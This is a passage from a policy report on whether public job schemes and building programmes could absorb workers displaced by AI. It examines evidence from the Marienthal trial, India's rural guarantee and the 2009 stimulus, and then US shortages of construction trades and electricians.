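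In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the trial in three ways. They paired similar people among the first 62 participants and chose at random which person in each pair would start four months earlier. They compared the town with a weighted average of similar towns, using weights fixed before the trial began. They also interviewed long-term unemployed people in three of those towns.

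Long-term unemployment almost disappeared, and eligible people spent 555 more days in work over three and a half years. Part of the gain came from jobs outside the scheme, as unsubsidised employment rose by 17 percent and self-employment doubled. Participants also had more structure to their day, more social contact and a stronger sense that others valued them, although their physical health hardly changed. Insurance payments, the main alternative to public jobs, would supply the income but probably not these other benefits.

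The study found no sign that guaranteed jobs crowded out ordinary ones. If every guaranteed job had replaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen from 3 to 4.5 percent of the labour force, or about 60 people, which the study could have detected. People also did not wait for their guaranteed job. Those in their first months of unemployment found work faster than their counterparts in the comparison towns. The employment service's spending rose by 28 percent at first, but the extra cost shrank after 18 months as participants moved into unsubsidised work.

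The design is strong for a small trial, but it cannot show what a national scheme would do. Gramatneusiedl's figures would not include any jobs lost in neighbouring towns. The participants had also been out of work so long that few employers were competing for them, whereas more would compete for an accountant dismissed last month.

### India's rural guarantee

India has run a national job guarantee. Under its original law, rural households could choose when to take their 100 days of paid manual work. *Why Guarantee Employment?* (Zimmermann, 2014) shows in a model that this flexibility let households use the scheme as a regular source of income or as a safety net after a bad harvest.

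The government introduced the scheme in stages, so economists could compare districts that had it early with those still waiting. Imbert and Papp (2012), in *Labor Market Effects of Social Programs*, conclude that public work crowded out private work and raised wages, both by enough to matter when judging the policy. Higher wages helped poor households that depend on wage work but raised costs for households that hire them. However, Kasy and Lehner cite a 2023 study by Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that a reform to the scheme brought large benefits to the wider economy with no loss of private jobs.

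One possible explanation is that when a village has only a few landowners, they can keep pay low by hiring fewer people than they could use. If public jobs force them to pay more, more people are willing to work for them, and private employment can rise. Where many employers compete for workers, a higher wage is more likely to reduce hiring. American building firms are probably closer to the second case.

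India's Parliament replaced its rural job guarantee law in December 2025. The new law guarantees 125 days of work a year instead of 100, but it makes most states pay 40 percent of the cost and limits how much the central government contributes to each. It also lets states suspend the work for up to 60 days in the busiest farming seasons, when public jobs would compete most directly with private ones.

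Supporters of job guarantees blame the weak results of past schemes on governments' lack of commitment. Tcherneva (2026), in *After the Wreckage*, writes that such schemes have almost always been underfunded and temporary by design. Argentina's Plan Jefes, for example, ended too soon for anyone to study its long-term benefits, and its successor steered women towards cash payments although they preferred the jobs. Tcherneva also welcomes competition with private employers because it forces them to improve pay and conditions. That is a reasonable aim, but it is different from creating additional jobs. Lack of money also cannot explain why the WPA, which was large and lasted eight years, seems to have reduced private employment in big cities.

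### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | People hired | After the job | Other jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPA, 1935–43 | Poor households without work | Many went into war industries | Estimates from none to more than one per WPA job |
| US census, 2010 | Mostly applicants with high test scores | No lasting change on average; large gains for the lowest scorers | Few or none in total |
| US grants to states and cities, 1973–82 | Unemployed and disadvantaged people | Varied with the type of work and participant | From a fifth to nearly all replaced posts that cities would have funded |
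| Future Jobs Fund, 2009–11 | Young people long on benefits | 11 points more likely to be in unsubsidised work | Not measured |
| Marienthal, 2020–24 | Everyone out of work for nine months or more | More unsubsidised work and self-employment | None found in the town |
| India, from 2006 | Rural households that asked for work | No fixed end; households returned when they chose | Some in one study, none in another |

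The people who gained most were those employers tended to overlook, such as the lowest scorers on the census test and Austrians who had been out of work for a year. An experienced office worker is more like the high scorers, most of whom would have found some work anyway. A graduate who has never had an office job falls between the two. The British results are somewhat encouraging for these graduates, although those schemes were for young people with worse prospects.

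Pay is the hardest part of these schemes to adapt for workers displaced by AI. Most of the schemes paid little, and the WPA did so on purpose. An analyst who earned $90,000 might not take a public job at $40,000 until savings ran out. If the government offered $90,000 instead, it would have to turn away many people who already had jobs. A waiting period like Marienthal's nine months would reduce that problem, but the analyst would need something to live on in the meantime.

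Service projects such as sewing rooms, school lunches, libraries and adult classes provided 20 to 25 percent of the WPA's jobs in its first five years. The WPA used some of them to employ jobless white-collar and professional workers, and did not usually send clerks to dig roads. Research and record-keeping projects accounted for 3 to 5 percent of all WPA jobs. A government could still hire former office workers to teach or run recreation centres, but compiling records is the kind of work that AI systems now do cheaply. A modern scheme would therefore have to rely more on the physical and caring jobs that the WPA gave mainly to people who had not worked in offices.

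In a slump, temporary public jobs can also end when private hiring recovers. The WPA shrank from 3.3 million workers in November 1938 to 42,000 in June 1943 because private employers and war factories were hiring again. If AI has taken over claims processing, a clerk's old job will not come back when the economy improves. Three years of public work would help her only if it led to a different occupation, and none of these studies tested whether it does so for experienced office workers.

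The census figures may also understate how much such workers would need a public job. High scorers in 2010 could usually find other work because the recession had not made their skills obsolete. If AI shrinks several office occupations at once, more displaced workers will be unable to find similar jobs, and public jobs would displace less private work than in 2010.

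## How many jobs does public spending on building and energy create?

The Works Progress Administration kept its wage bill at about 69 percent of total costs by choosing simple work such as road repair. Modern houses, power lines and reactors need far more materials, machinery and design, so less of the money goes to workers on the site. Khanna's $62 billion would pay a million people $62,000 each if the government hired them directly. Spent on ordinary housebuilding, it would pay roughly 160,000 builders for a year, plus people in factories and shops, who are much harder to count.

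### The size of the two industries

American construction firms employed 8.37 million people in October 2026, about one in 19 payroll jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Of these, 3.3 million worked on homes, 3.9 million on other buildings and 1.2 million on heavy construction such as roads and power lines. Adding a million workers would enlarge the industry by 12 percent, which would take eight years at the previous year's pace of 124,000. Only 363,000 unemployed people had last worked for a construction firm, so most of the million would have to come from elsewhere.

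Payrolls in homebuilding fell by about 40,000 over the same year while the rest of the construction industry grew, so a housing programme would start with slightly more spare workers than one for roads or power plants. But AI could displace far more people than either programme could employ. Professional and business services, finance and information together employ 34 million people, though not all of them do desk work. If a tenth of those jobs disappeared, about 3.4 million people would be affected, equal to two-fifths of the construction workforce.

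Energy looks just as large in the official figures. MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew* gives the total as 8.4 million jobs in 2025, 86,000 fewer than a year earlier. But that total includes roughly 2.5 million jobs making, distributing and repairing motor vehicles. The appendix to the Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026) shows that another 2.1 million energy jobs are with construction firms, so adding the two industries together counts those jobs twice. The department also includes any worker who spends part of their time on energy, such as an electrician who occasionally connects solar panels.

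About 1.28 million of these builders work on energy efficiency, which includes insulation and better heating systems. Another 555,000 build grids, pipelines and storage, and 294,000 work on power generation. Private utilities, which run much of the system once it is built, employ only 611,500 people, including those in water and gas.

Energy employed 76 million people worldwide in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's latest annual count, *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025). The total includes jobs in energy efficiency and vehicle manufacturing, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Employment 2025*. It rose by 2.2 percent that year, or about 1.6 million jobs. If the United States added a million energy workers in one year, that would equal more than half of the worldwide increase in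 2024.

### From a project budget to jobs on the site

The number of people a project employs on its site depends on the labour share, the fraction of its cost that goes on their pay:

on-site job-years = budget × labour share ÷ annual pay

The best evidence on labour's share of road spending is *Putting America to work, where?* (Garin, 2019), a study of highway money in the 2009 stimulus. Each extra dollar of construction spending in a county raised local construction payrolls by about 30 cents over the following five years.

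Suppose a city spends $100 million on housing, $70 million of that goes to the building contractor, and 30 percent of the contract goes on wages, as in Garin's road projects. Site workers are then paid $21 million in total. For a $100 million solar farm, suppose site workers' pay takes only 10 percent, because factories make the panels and crews mainly bolt them to frames and connect them. The other figures in the table are also assumptions, including annual pay of $80,000, which is close to the average private-sector wage of $38 an hour over a full-time year.

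| Where the money goes | Housing, $100 million | Solar farm, $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Land | $15 million | $2 million |
| Design, permits, finance, profit and grid connection | $15 million | $23 million |
| Materials, machinery and contractors' overheads | $49 million | $65 million |
| Pay for workers on the site | $21 million | $10 million |
| On-site job-years | about 260 | 125 |
| Cost per on-site job-year | $381,000 | $800,000 |

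On these assumptions, employing a million builders for a year would take about $380 billion of spending on housing or $800 billion on solar farms. If pay were lower, the same money would employ more people. At $62,000, the wage implied by Khanna's plan, the housing project would employ about 340 people for a year, about a fifth of the 1,600 whom the city could hire directly with $100 million at that wage.

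The public cost per job can be much lower for housing, because buyers and tenants pay for homes. If the government covered a fifth of a project's cost, it would spend about $76,000 per on-site job-year. Some of those homes would have been built anyway, so the cost per additional job would be higher, as with any partial subsidy.

### How input-output models count the other jobs

Money that is not spent on site also supports jobs. Economists divide the jobs that spending creates into three groups, which the Department of Energy's appendix illustrates with the solar industry. People at a firm that installs panels have direct jobs. People who make panels or do the installer's accounts have indirect jobs. Induced jobs come from what all these workers buy with their wages, such as restaurant meals. The department's own survey counts only direct jobs, but it defines them more broadly than most studies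 do and includes panel makers.

Most studies estimate the other two groups with an input-output model, which starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its output. Suppose builders spend 30 cents of each dollar on materials, and materials firms spend 20 cents of each dollar on one another's products. If the government buys $1 million of construction, builders order $300,000 of materials. To fill those orders, materials firms buy $60,000 from one another, then $12,000, and so on. Materials orders total $300,000 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or $375,000.

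Suppose a $1 million project uses $375,000 of materials. If builders employ four people per $1 million of output and materials firms employ two, the project supports 4 direct and 0.75 indirect job-years. At $80,000 each, these workers earn $380,000. If they spend half of it on local services that employ ten people per $1 million, that adds 1.9 induced job-years. The total is then about 6.7 job-years, only four of them on the site.

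Real models do the same for hundreds of industries at once. Let f be the list of what the government buys from each industry, A the table of purchases between industries, and x the total output of each industry. Output has to cover both the government's order and what industries need from one another, so

x = Ax + f, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's output by its jobs per dollar gives the total.

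The best-known job estimate is for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered tax credits, grants and loans for clean energy. The Sling's *Skip the Spending Plans. Head Directly to Government Jobs* reports that the Political Economy Research Institute at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the act's climate, energy and environmental spending would create more than 9 million jobs over a decade. These are job-years, so the estimate amounts to about 900,000 people at work at any one time. That is about half a percent of the labour force, close to the small scenario of 1 million displaced workers.

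Even 900,000 is a gross figure. A standard input-output model assumes that every industry can hire as many people as it needs at current pay. It does not account for electricians who leave other employers to work on a new wind farm, or for wind farms that would have gone ahead without the law. Nor does it subtract jobs lost because of the taxes or borrowing that pay for the programme, or because cheaper wind power closes a coal plant. The model also relies on past purchasing patterns, so it overstates American jobs if firms now import more of their equipment. These omissions matter less in a deep slump.

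The Biden White House counted about 330,000 jobs from clean energy projects in the law's first two years, according to The Sling. This figure and the larger one measure different things, because the White House did not try to count every job created by workers' spending, such as on restaurant meals, and spending under the law was still increasing. But voters could see only the smaller number. The Sling blames that number on the slow process of awarding contracts before anyone can hire, and argues that governments should employ people directly.

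The decade of spending in the forecast will not happen as planned, because Congress and President Trump cut many of the credits short in July 2025. Credits for home efficiency improvements expired at the end of that year, and new wind and solar projects had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. Solar generation lost about 11,100 jobs in 2025 and wind about 2,700. NOTUS's *Energy Jobs Fell in Almost Every Sector Last Year* (2026) links the wider fall in energy jobs to automation as well as to the administration's move away from green energy. The construction deadline also gave developers a reason to start projects sooner, which may have delayed some of the losses. A jobs programme that relies on tax credits carries this political risk until its projects are built.

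### What the 2009 stimulus achieved

Economists can test claims about job creation against the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, which committed roughly $800 billion during a severe recession. Most of the money went to tax cuts, benefits and grants to states. Infrastructure received $105 billion, including $48 billion for transport, according to the Van Alen Institute, a New York design organisation.

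Researchers compared states by how much stimulus money they received under fixed formulas set by Congress. A state with many miles of federal highway, for example, received more road money however many jobs it had lost. Comparing states by total aid would be misleading, because states in deeper trouble drew more. If states that received more formula money also gained more jobs, the stimulus is the likely reason.

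With this method, Wilson (2012) found about eight jobs for every $1 million in the first year, or $125,000 per job. Feyrer and Sacerdote, in *Did the Stimulus Stimulate?*, estimated $170,000 per job by comparing states and about $400,000 from changes over time within states. Dube, Kaplan and Zipperer (2014), in *Excess Capacity and Heterogeneity in the Fiscal Multiplier*, compared counties and found an average of 0.75 job-years per $100,000 over two years, with larger effects where more people were out of work. Chodorow-Reich, in *Geographic Cross-Sectional Fiscal Multipliers*, reanalysed three earlier studies and newer data and estimated about $50,000 per job, the lowest of these figures.

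| Study | Comparison | Cost per job or job-year |
|---|---|---|
| Chodorow-Reich | States, 2009 and 2010 combined | about $50,000 |
| Dube and colleagues | Counties, two-year average | about $133,000 |
| Wilson | States, first year | $125,000 |
| Feyrer | States compared with each other | $170,000 |
| Feyrer | States over time | about $400,000 |

Consumer prices have risen by about half since then, so the lowest figure is about $75,000 in today's money and Wilson's is nearly $190,000. The estimates differ partly because the economists counted jobs differently. Chodorow-Reich added up the extra employment over two years, whereas a count of jobs on one date misses earlier work.

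The $50,000 estimate is much lower than the cost of an on-site job in the housing example because it covers every kind of job in a state, including those in shops and hospitals. It is also based partly on grants to states through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and states could use that money to avoid laying off staff. An earlier study of those grants alone estimated a cost of about $26,000 per job-year. Feyrer and Sacerdote found that education grants created no additional jobs, but that infrastructure spending and support for poor households had strong effects. When they excluded the education grants, the cost per job fell below $100,000.

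These comparisons between states do not directly measure the effect on the whole country. If Ohio's stimulus money buys machinery from Indiana, the resulting Indiana jobs are not counted as an effect of Ohio's money, which makes the spending look less effective. The comparisons also miss national effects, such as higher taxes or interest rates, because these reach all states at once. In 2009 the Federal Reserve was holding interest rates near zero and did not want to offset the stimulus. In a tighter economy, it might well raise them if a large building programme pushed up wages and prices.

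Equitable Growth's *What have we learned about geographic cross-sectional fiscal multipliers?*, Chodorow-Reich's summary of the research, also reports an output multiplier of about 1.75, meaning that each extra dollar of spending raised a state's output by about $1.75. Dividing output per worker by the cost per job gives roughly the same measure. For example, output of $87,500 per worker and a cost of $50,000 per job give a multiplier of 1.75. At the same output per worker, a project that cost $381,000 for each job it created, with no effects elsewhere, would have a multiplier of only about 0.2.

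### Who got the construction jobs, and when

Studies of building and energy projects give less reason for optimism than studies of the whole stimulus. The 30 cents of extra construction pay per dollar that Garin found is about what one would expect if firms spent the road money as usual and hired locally. But Garin did not find a clear rise in total employment in those counties. Road builders may have recruited from other local firms, or other effects may have been too small for the data to detect. Either possibility is a reason to doubt that a road programme would revive a town that has lost its insurance offices.

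The green part of the 2009 US stimulus created jobs slowly. David Popp, Francesco Vona, Giovanni Marin and Ziqiao Chen estimated in 2020 that every $1 million of it created about 15 jobs. Most appeared between 2013 and 2017, after the recession had ended, with little sign of an effect in the early years. Nearly all of the new jobs were manual, and nearly half were in construction or waste management, yet manual wages did not rise. The gains were largest in areas where many people already had suitable skills. A claims clerk who had lost her job would probably have benefited late, and only if she lived in one of those areas.

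Garett Jones and Daniel Rothschild of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, asked organisations that received stimulus money where their new staff had come from. In their 2011 results, 42 percent of the people hired had been unemployed and 47 percent came straight from another employer. The rest had been studying or outside the labour force. Unemployment was above 9 percent at the time, and the share of unemployed recruits would probably be lower now.

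The 42 percent is not itself the share of jobs that were additional because, as with the census, an employer who loses a bricklayer to the scheme may hire an unemployed one instead. In 2010 some employers would have left the post empty because business was poor, and in a boom they might search for months without finding another bricklayer. Sherk's *Additional Infrastructure Spending Would Employ Few New Workers*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that most workers on new federal projects would come from existing projects, because infrastructure now depends more on machinery and skill than on physical labour. The Jones and Rothschild survey gives this argument some support, but it also found that about two in five of the workers hired had been unemployed.

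### Building a power plant and running it

Construction jobs end when the plant opens. Building two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia employed about 9,000 people on site at its peak, and running them takes about 800. Nuclear power provides an unusually large number of permanent jobs because a reactor needs operators, guards and maintenance staff around the clock. A large solar farm needs only a small team because it has no fuel to handle and few moving parts.

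National figures show the same difference, though it is smaller. PV Tech's *E2* (2025), which covers a report by the business group E2, reports 370,556 solar jobs in 2024, of which 181,671 were in construction. Many of the others were in manufacturing, sales and engineering, which also depend on a steady flow of new projects. Across all types of power generation, construction firms employ 294,000 people, while utilities employ 192,000 to run the plants they own. The utility figure leaves out plants owned by independent companies, including many wind and solar farms, so the true ratio of construction jobs to operating jobs is lower than these numbers suggest.

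Running a project can provide more job-years than building it while employing very few people. If five people run the $100 million solar farm for 30 years, they work 150 job-years, compared with 125 to build it. But those five jobs would do almost nothing to absorb thousands of displaced workers within a few years.

To keep the same builders at work, a government therefore has to start new projects every year. Employing 100,000 people continuously on solar farms like this one would take 800 new farms a year, at a total cost of $80 billion. Once the country had enough solar farms, the builders would be out of work unless they could move to something else. Repair and insulation work is less likely to run out, because the country has a great many buildings and pipes, and they keep wearing out.

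Even famous projects employed few people by the standards of a national jobs programme. The Hoover Dam employed at most 5,200 workers at a time, and two of the Tennessee Valley Authority's best-known dams employed about 4,000 each, according to Maine's Press Herald. The newspaper calculated that it would have taken 300 Hoover Dams to employ just the people who lost their jobs in the two months before Barack Obama took office. Employing the 5 million displaced workers in the middle scenario would take more than 900.

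### Waiting for permits and designs

A builder cannot hire a crew until someone has designed the project, bought the land and obtained permits. The 2009 stimulus favoured "shovel-ready" projects that had already passed these stages, and many of them resurfaced rural roads. The Van Alen Institute points out that agencies had designed these projects but left them unbuilt, which suggests that they were not the agencies' priorities. The government often had to choose between creating jobs quickly and funding the projects it most wanted.

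Larger projects came too late for the recession. Pedestrian Observations' *Infrastructure, Stimulus, and Jobs*, a post on a public transport blog, cites the extension of Boston's Green Line light rail, which it describes as a product of the stimulus. Most of the extension was built near the peak of the following boom, when labour was so short that contractors offered a full day's pay with overtime for five hours of night work. Governing's *The Economic Lessons Biden Learned from Obama and Roosevelt* concludes that infrastructure brings long-term development but does little for employment in the short run.

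These delays might matter less for workers displaced by AI than for workers laid off in a recession. If the lost office jobs do not come back, many displaced workers may still be looking for work when construction of a delayed bridge begins. But a government that waited for clear evidence of mass layoffs before designing projects would delay the construction jobs by years.

Some work can start sooner. Insulating an occupied house needs little design and no new land, and a city that already holds permits for public housing can build as soon as it has the money. Preparing plans in advance, as the WPA's final report urged, would shorten the delay, though keeping the designs and permits up to date costs money.

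### Should governments choose projects for their jobs?

Pedestrian Observations argues that the case for an infrastructure project should not include the number of jobs it creates. Labour is a cost, like concrete, and a railway that takes twice as many people to build costs more without benefiting passengers more. Once politicians advertise jobs as a benefit, contractors and unions can demand more staff than the work needs. Construction trades also take years to learn, so they are a poor option for people who lose jobs in shops and restaurants. The post concludes that a government that wants to reduce unemployment should give people cash to spend, and judge infrastructure by its value to users.

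*How federal infrastructure investment can put America to work*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues instead that a large programme can speed up re-employment and prevent lasting damage to careers. Its designers would need to consider from the start who is likely to get the jobs, how good the jobs are and what training recruits need, as well as how many jobs there are. Such planning is a sensible answer to the complaint that ordinary projects hire people who already have work, but each added condition can make a project slower and more expensive. Sherk estimates that the Davis–Bacon Act, which requires contractors on federal projects to pay prevailing local wages, raises costs by almost 10 percent.

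The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the true cost of labour depends on what the workers would otherwise be doing. Suppose a bridge costs $100 million, including $30 million in wages, and is worth $90 million to the people who will use it. If every worker would otherwise have had an equally productive job, building the bridge wastes $10 million. If workers earning half the wages would otherwise have been unemployed and producing nothing, the country gives up only $85 million of other output, so the bridge is worth building. The project breaks even when a third of the wages go to people who would otherwise have been unemployed.

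Job creation can therefore justify a project whose other benefits fall slightly short of its cost, but not one whose benefits fall far short. Had the bridge been worth only $60 million, even hiring only unemployed people would not have justified building it. The case for a solar farm depends even more on the value of its electricity, because wages are such a small part of the cost. Jobs matter more in work such as insulation, where wages usually take a larger share of the budget and recruits need less training than electricians do.

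## Is there a shortage of skilled trades workers, and how fast can more be trained?

Any large building programme needs qualified electricians, plumbers and carpenters as well as newcomers. If those workers are all employed already, extra public money mostly raises their pay. American figures for 2026 show that electricians are scarce near big data-centre projects, but that housebuilding has spare workers and there is no general shortage of builders. Electricians take four or five years to qualify, so a scheme that began in 2027 would depend until about 2031 on people already in the trade or in training.

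### Where the shortage figures come from

The most quoted American figure comes from Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association of mostly non-union contractors. In January 2026 it estimated that construction had to attract 349,000 net new workers that year to meet demand, and 456,000 in 2027. According to Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026), ABC's economists start with forecasts of construction spending and allow about 3,450 workers for each additional $1 billion. They then adjust for unfilled vacancies, unemployment among builders and expected retirements.

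Most of the 349,000 would replace people who retire, so hiring all of them would add fewer than 175,000 workers to the industry. The estimate also depends heavily on the spending forecast. In January 2025 ABC expected the industry to need 499,000 workers in 2026, according to FloorDaily's *Construction Industry Needs 439,000 New Workers in 2025* (2025). A year later it had cut that number to 349,000. At 3,450 workers per $1 billion, a drop of about $43 billion in forecast spending, or about 2 percent of the country's annual construction spending, would be enough to explain the cut.

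ABC's members pay builders' wages, so they benefit from a larger pool of workers. ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, warns that missing the target would push up labour costs, but this would also mean higher pay for workers such as electricians. The same announcement asks Congress for a new visa system for foreign workers and promotes ABC's own apprenticeships. These interests don't make the estimate wrong, but it measures how many people contractors would like to hire at close to current pay.

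In its occupational handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 81,000 openings for electricians a year through 2034, which *AI is great if you're an electrician* (Snow, 2026) misreports as a shortage. The bureau expects the number of electricians to rise from 818,700 in 2024 to 896,100 in 2034, or about 7,700 a year. The other 73,000 openings a year, nine in ten, come from people who retire, leave the labour force or move to another occupation. The projected growth can only happen if employers fill these openings, so the 81,000 is not a count of missing workers. The bureau's newer projections, for 2025 to 2035, lower the figure to 72,700 openings a year.

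Electricians' unions have their own figures. Fore (2026), in *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat*, cites projections that AI will require more than 300,000 new electricians over the next decade and that about 200,000 current electricians will retire. Even if the two figures don't overlap, they total about 50,000 a year, fewer than the annual openings the government already projects. An undated page from IBEW Local 3, the New York branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, misreports 6 percent growth over ten years as 6 percent a year.

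In Britain, the Construction Industry Training Board, which building firms fund through a levy, estimated in 2025 that the industry would need about 239,000 extra workers over five years. That is about 48,000 a year, or roughly 2 percent of the workforce, compared with 4 percent for ABC's figure. In the European Union, the European Labour Authority regularly lists electricians, plumbers and welders among the occupations that many countries struggle to fill. Its lists rely largely on reports from national employment services, which show which jobs employers find hard to fill but not how many workers are missing.

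### Testing for a shortage

Economists usually say an occupation is short of workers when employers want to hire more people at current pay than are able and willing to do the job, and the gap persists. Normally pay would rise until the gap closed, so a shortage should show up as pay rising faster than in other work, more vacancies than jobseekers, or longer hours for existing workers.

| Sign of a shortage | Construction | Comparison |
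|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | 259,000 at the end of October 2026 | 363,000 unemployed people who last worked in construction |
| Average hourly pay, non-managers | Up 4.8 percent in the year to June 2026 | Up 3.4 percent across the private sector |
| Pay for a fixed mix of jobs | Up 3.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Up 3.2 percent for all workers in the year to June |
| Weekly hours, all staff | 39.2 in May 2026 | 39.0 a year earlier |

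Phillips (2026) reports in *Construction's labor market turnover sped up in October* that vacancies were 32 percent higher than a year before, although they had fallen by 16.5 percent in a month. Three percent of construction jobs were unfilled. There were still about 1.4 unemployed builders for every vacancy, which is evidence against a general shortage. But an unemployed roofer in Atlanta cannot fill a vacancy for an electrician in Virginia, so there could still be shortages in particular trades and places.

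Construction pay has risen faster than pay elsewhere when measured by average hourly pay, but not when measured by the Employment Cost Index. Builders who are not managers earned 20.6 percent more per hour than similar private-sector workers in June 2026, up from 18.3 percent two years earlier, according to data compiled by the Associated General Contractors of America (2026), another trade body. But average pay also rises when lower-paid builders lose their jobs or when everyone works more overtime. The Employment Cost Index avoids both problems because it follows the same mix of jobs from quarter to quarter and leaves out overtime premiums. On that index, construction pay rose by about 3.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database (FRED's *Employment Cost Index* (2026)), compared with 3.2 percent for all workers in the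 year to June, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The shift of construction jobs away from homebuilding explains only a little of the difference between the two measures. Homebuilding firms paid $35.27 an hour in May 2026 and firms constructing other buildings paid $41.12, but too few jobs shifted to add even 0.2 percentage points to growth in average pay. Overtime, more work in expensive regions and fewer beginners may account for the rest.

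The trend in the index is also ambiguous. In FRED's *Employment Cost Index* (2025), annual growth in construction pay rose from 2.4 percent at the end of 2024 to 4.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025. That fits ABC's warning in January 2025 that labour costs would accelerate. Growth then slowed, and pay did not rise at all in the winter, but in the spring and summer of 2026 it rose at about 4.4 percent a year. If that pace continues, the evidence for a shortage will become much stronger.

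Hours have barely changed. Non-managers worked an average of 39.7 hours a week in August 2024 and 39.9 a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table B-7. Average weekly hours and overtime of production and nonsupervisory employees*. In June 2026 the figure was 40.1. If firms could not find staff, they would probably have increased their existing workers' hours by more than 24 minutes a week in nearly two years.

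### Data centres, retirement and immigration

The shortage is concentrated around data centres, the warehouses full of computers that run AI. By late summer 2026, data-centre construction was up 46 percent on a year earlier, according to *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026) from NAHB, the homebuilders' association. Only half of American metropolitan areas had gained construction jobs over twelve months, with the largest gain in Houston and the largest loss in Atlanta, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). Obando's *Construction's latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work* (2026) describes contractors who are pessimistic because demand outside data centres is slow.

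Data centres need electricians more than any other trade. The electricians' union puts electrical work at 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building one. Microsoft's president calls the lack of electricians the biggest problem slowing the company's American expansion, and some of the electricians it employs travel 75 miles to work or move temporarily. Contractors also seem reluctant to let workers go. They laid off 99,000 people in August 2026, the lowest monthly total since the series began in 2000, according to Glass Magazine's *Construction Layoffs Fall to All-Time Low in August* (2026). Basu attributes this to weak housing alongside a data-centre boom that has made certain trades scarce.

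Housebuilding, by contrast, has been losing jobs. Hourly pay at its firms rose by only 1.6 percent in the year to May 2026, compared with 5.6 percent at specialist trade contractors, the group that includes electrical firms. Economists cited in Fortune (2026) still think the country needs 3 to 4 million more homes than normal construction would provide. But builders only hire when somebody pays for the houses. A public subsidy could do that, and it would compete less with data centres for electricians than spending on power lines would.

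Retirement is a weaker explanation for a shortage of electricians than it sounds. Nearly 30 percent of union electricians are between 50 and 70, and Basu says about a fifth of all electricians are over 55. If a trade's workers were spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 65, a third would be over 50 and 22 percent over 55, so by that standard electricians are not unusually old. As in any occupation, new recruits must steadily replace those who retire, which becomes a problem only if training shrinks or demand jumps.

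Immigration enforcement could matter more, because immigrants make up about a quarter of American construction workers. Border crossings fell steeply in 2025 and more undocumented people left the country voluntarily, though Basu says it is unclear how many have left the workforce. Construction workers' pay should be rising quickly if enforcement has already left housebuilders desperate for staff, but it is not, probably because demand for new houses has fallen too. Official payroll data also miss workers paid in cash. If a government paid for many more houses, the loss of workers would matter much more.

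### How someone becomes an electrician

A claims clerk who wanted to become an electrician would need a high school diploma and a place on an apprenticeship. Unions and contractors' associations run many apprenticeships, often jointly. Some people first work as an electrician's helper or attend a technical school that gives credit towards the apprenticeship. Military or construction experience can also shorten the training.

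The apprenticeship lasts four or five years. Each year the clerk would do about 2,000 hours of paid work under a qualified electrician, or 8,000 to 10,000 hours in total. She would also take classes on electrical theory, mathematics, blueprints, first aid and the National Electrical Code, on which most state and local requirements are based. Federal standards for registered apprenticeships recommend at least 144 hours of classes a year. Nicholas Bowman, an apprentice in Virginia, told Fore that he went to class two nights a week.

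Bowman earned about $42,000 in his first year and expected around $71,000 on qualifying. Around Washington, D.C., amid the data-centre boom, apprentices start at about $26 an hour and qualified union electricians earn about $59.50 an hour, or more than $120,000 a year. The national median for electricians was much lower, at $62,350 in May 2024, and a tenth of them earned less than $39,430.

Most states require a test and a licence at the end of the apprenticeship. A qualified electrician can then work unsupervised and train others. State rules and union agreements often limit how many apprentices each qualified worker may supervise on site, in some places to one and in others to two or three. Beginners can be electrocuted or fall, and a loose connection can start a fire years later, so relaxing these limits would be risky.

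### How slowly a trade grows

The length of the apprenticeship and the limit on supervision determine how fast the number of electricians can rise. Suppose a region has 1,000 qualified electricians, and 4 percent of them retire or change occupation each year. Training takes four years, and 60 percent of apprentices finish, slightly above the rate in the Australian trades. The region has to take on 67 apprentices a year to replace the 40 electricians who leave. The table shows what happens if it takes on more from the first year.

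| New apprentices a year | Qualified after 3 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 133 | 1,000 | 1,040 | 1,115 | 1,250 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 1,320 | 1,680 |

Doubling the intake adds no qualified electricians for three years and only 4 percent in the fourth. The last row shows about the largest steady intake possible under a limit of one apprentice per electrician, because 250 starters a year for four years make 1,000 apprentices. Every electrician in the region would have to take an apprentice, including those who work alone or mostly do small repairs.

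For a steadily growing trade, the yearly growth rate is roughly

growth = (apprentice places per qualified worker × completion rate ÷ years of training) − share who leave

With half a place per electrician, growth is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 4 − 0.04, or 3.5 percent a year. Raising the completion rate from 60 to 80 percent would increase it to 6 percent without adding places or supervisors. That makes a strong case for funding help for apprentices to finish, as well as recruiting more of them.

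A jobs scheme brings some benefit much sooner, because apprentices have a job and a wage from their first day. In the second row of the table, the larger intake means 67 more people at work in the first year. With the same increase per trained electrician nationwide, about 55,000 more people a year could start. That is an upper limit, because the official count of electricians includes apprentices. In the small scenario of 1 million displaced workers, this one trade could take in about one in twenty of them each year.

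A training drive would also slow down projects at first in a region already short of electricians. An electrician who spends a tenth of her time teaching does a tenth less wiring, and a first-year apprentice may not make up for it. Extra subsidies for apprentices achieve little if colleges have no room for them, as Australia found.

### Jobs that people can learn in weeks

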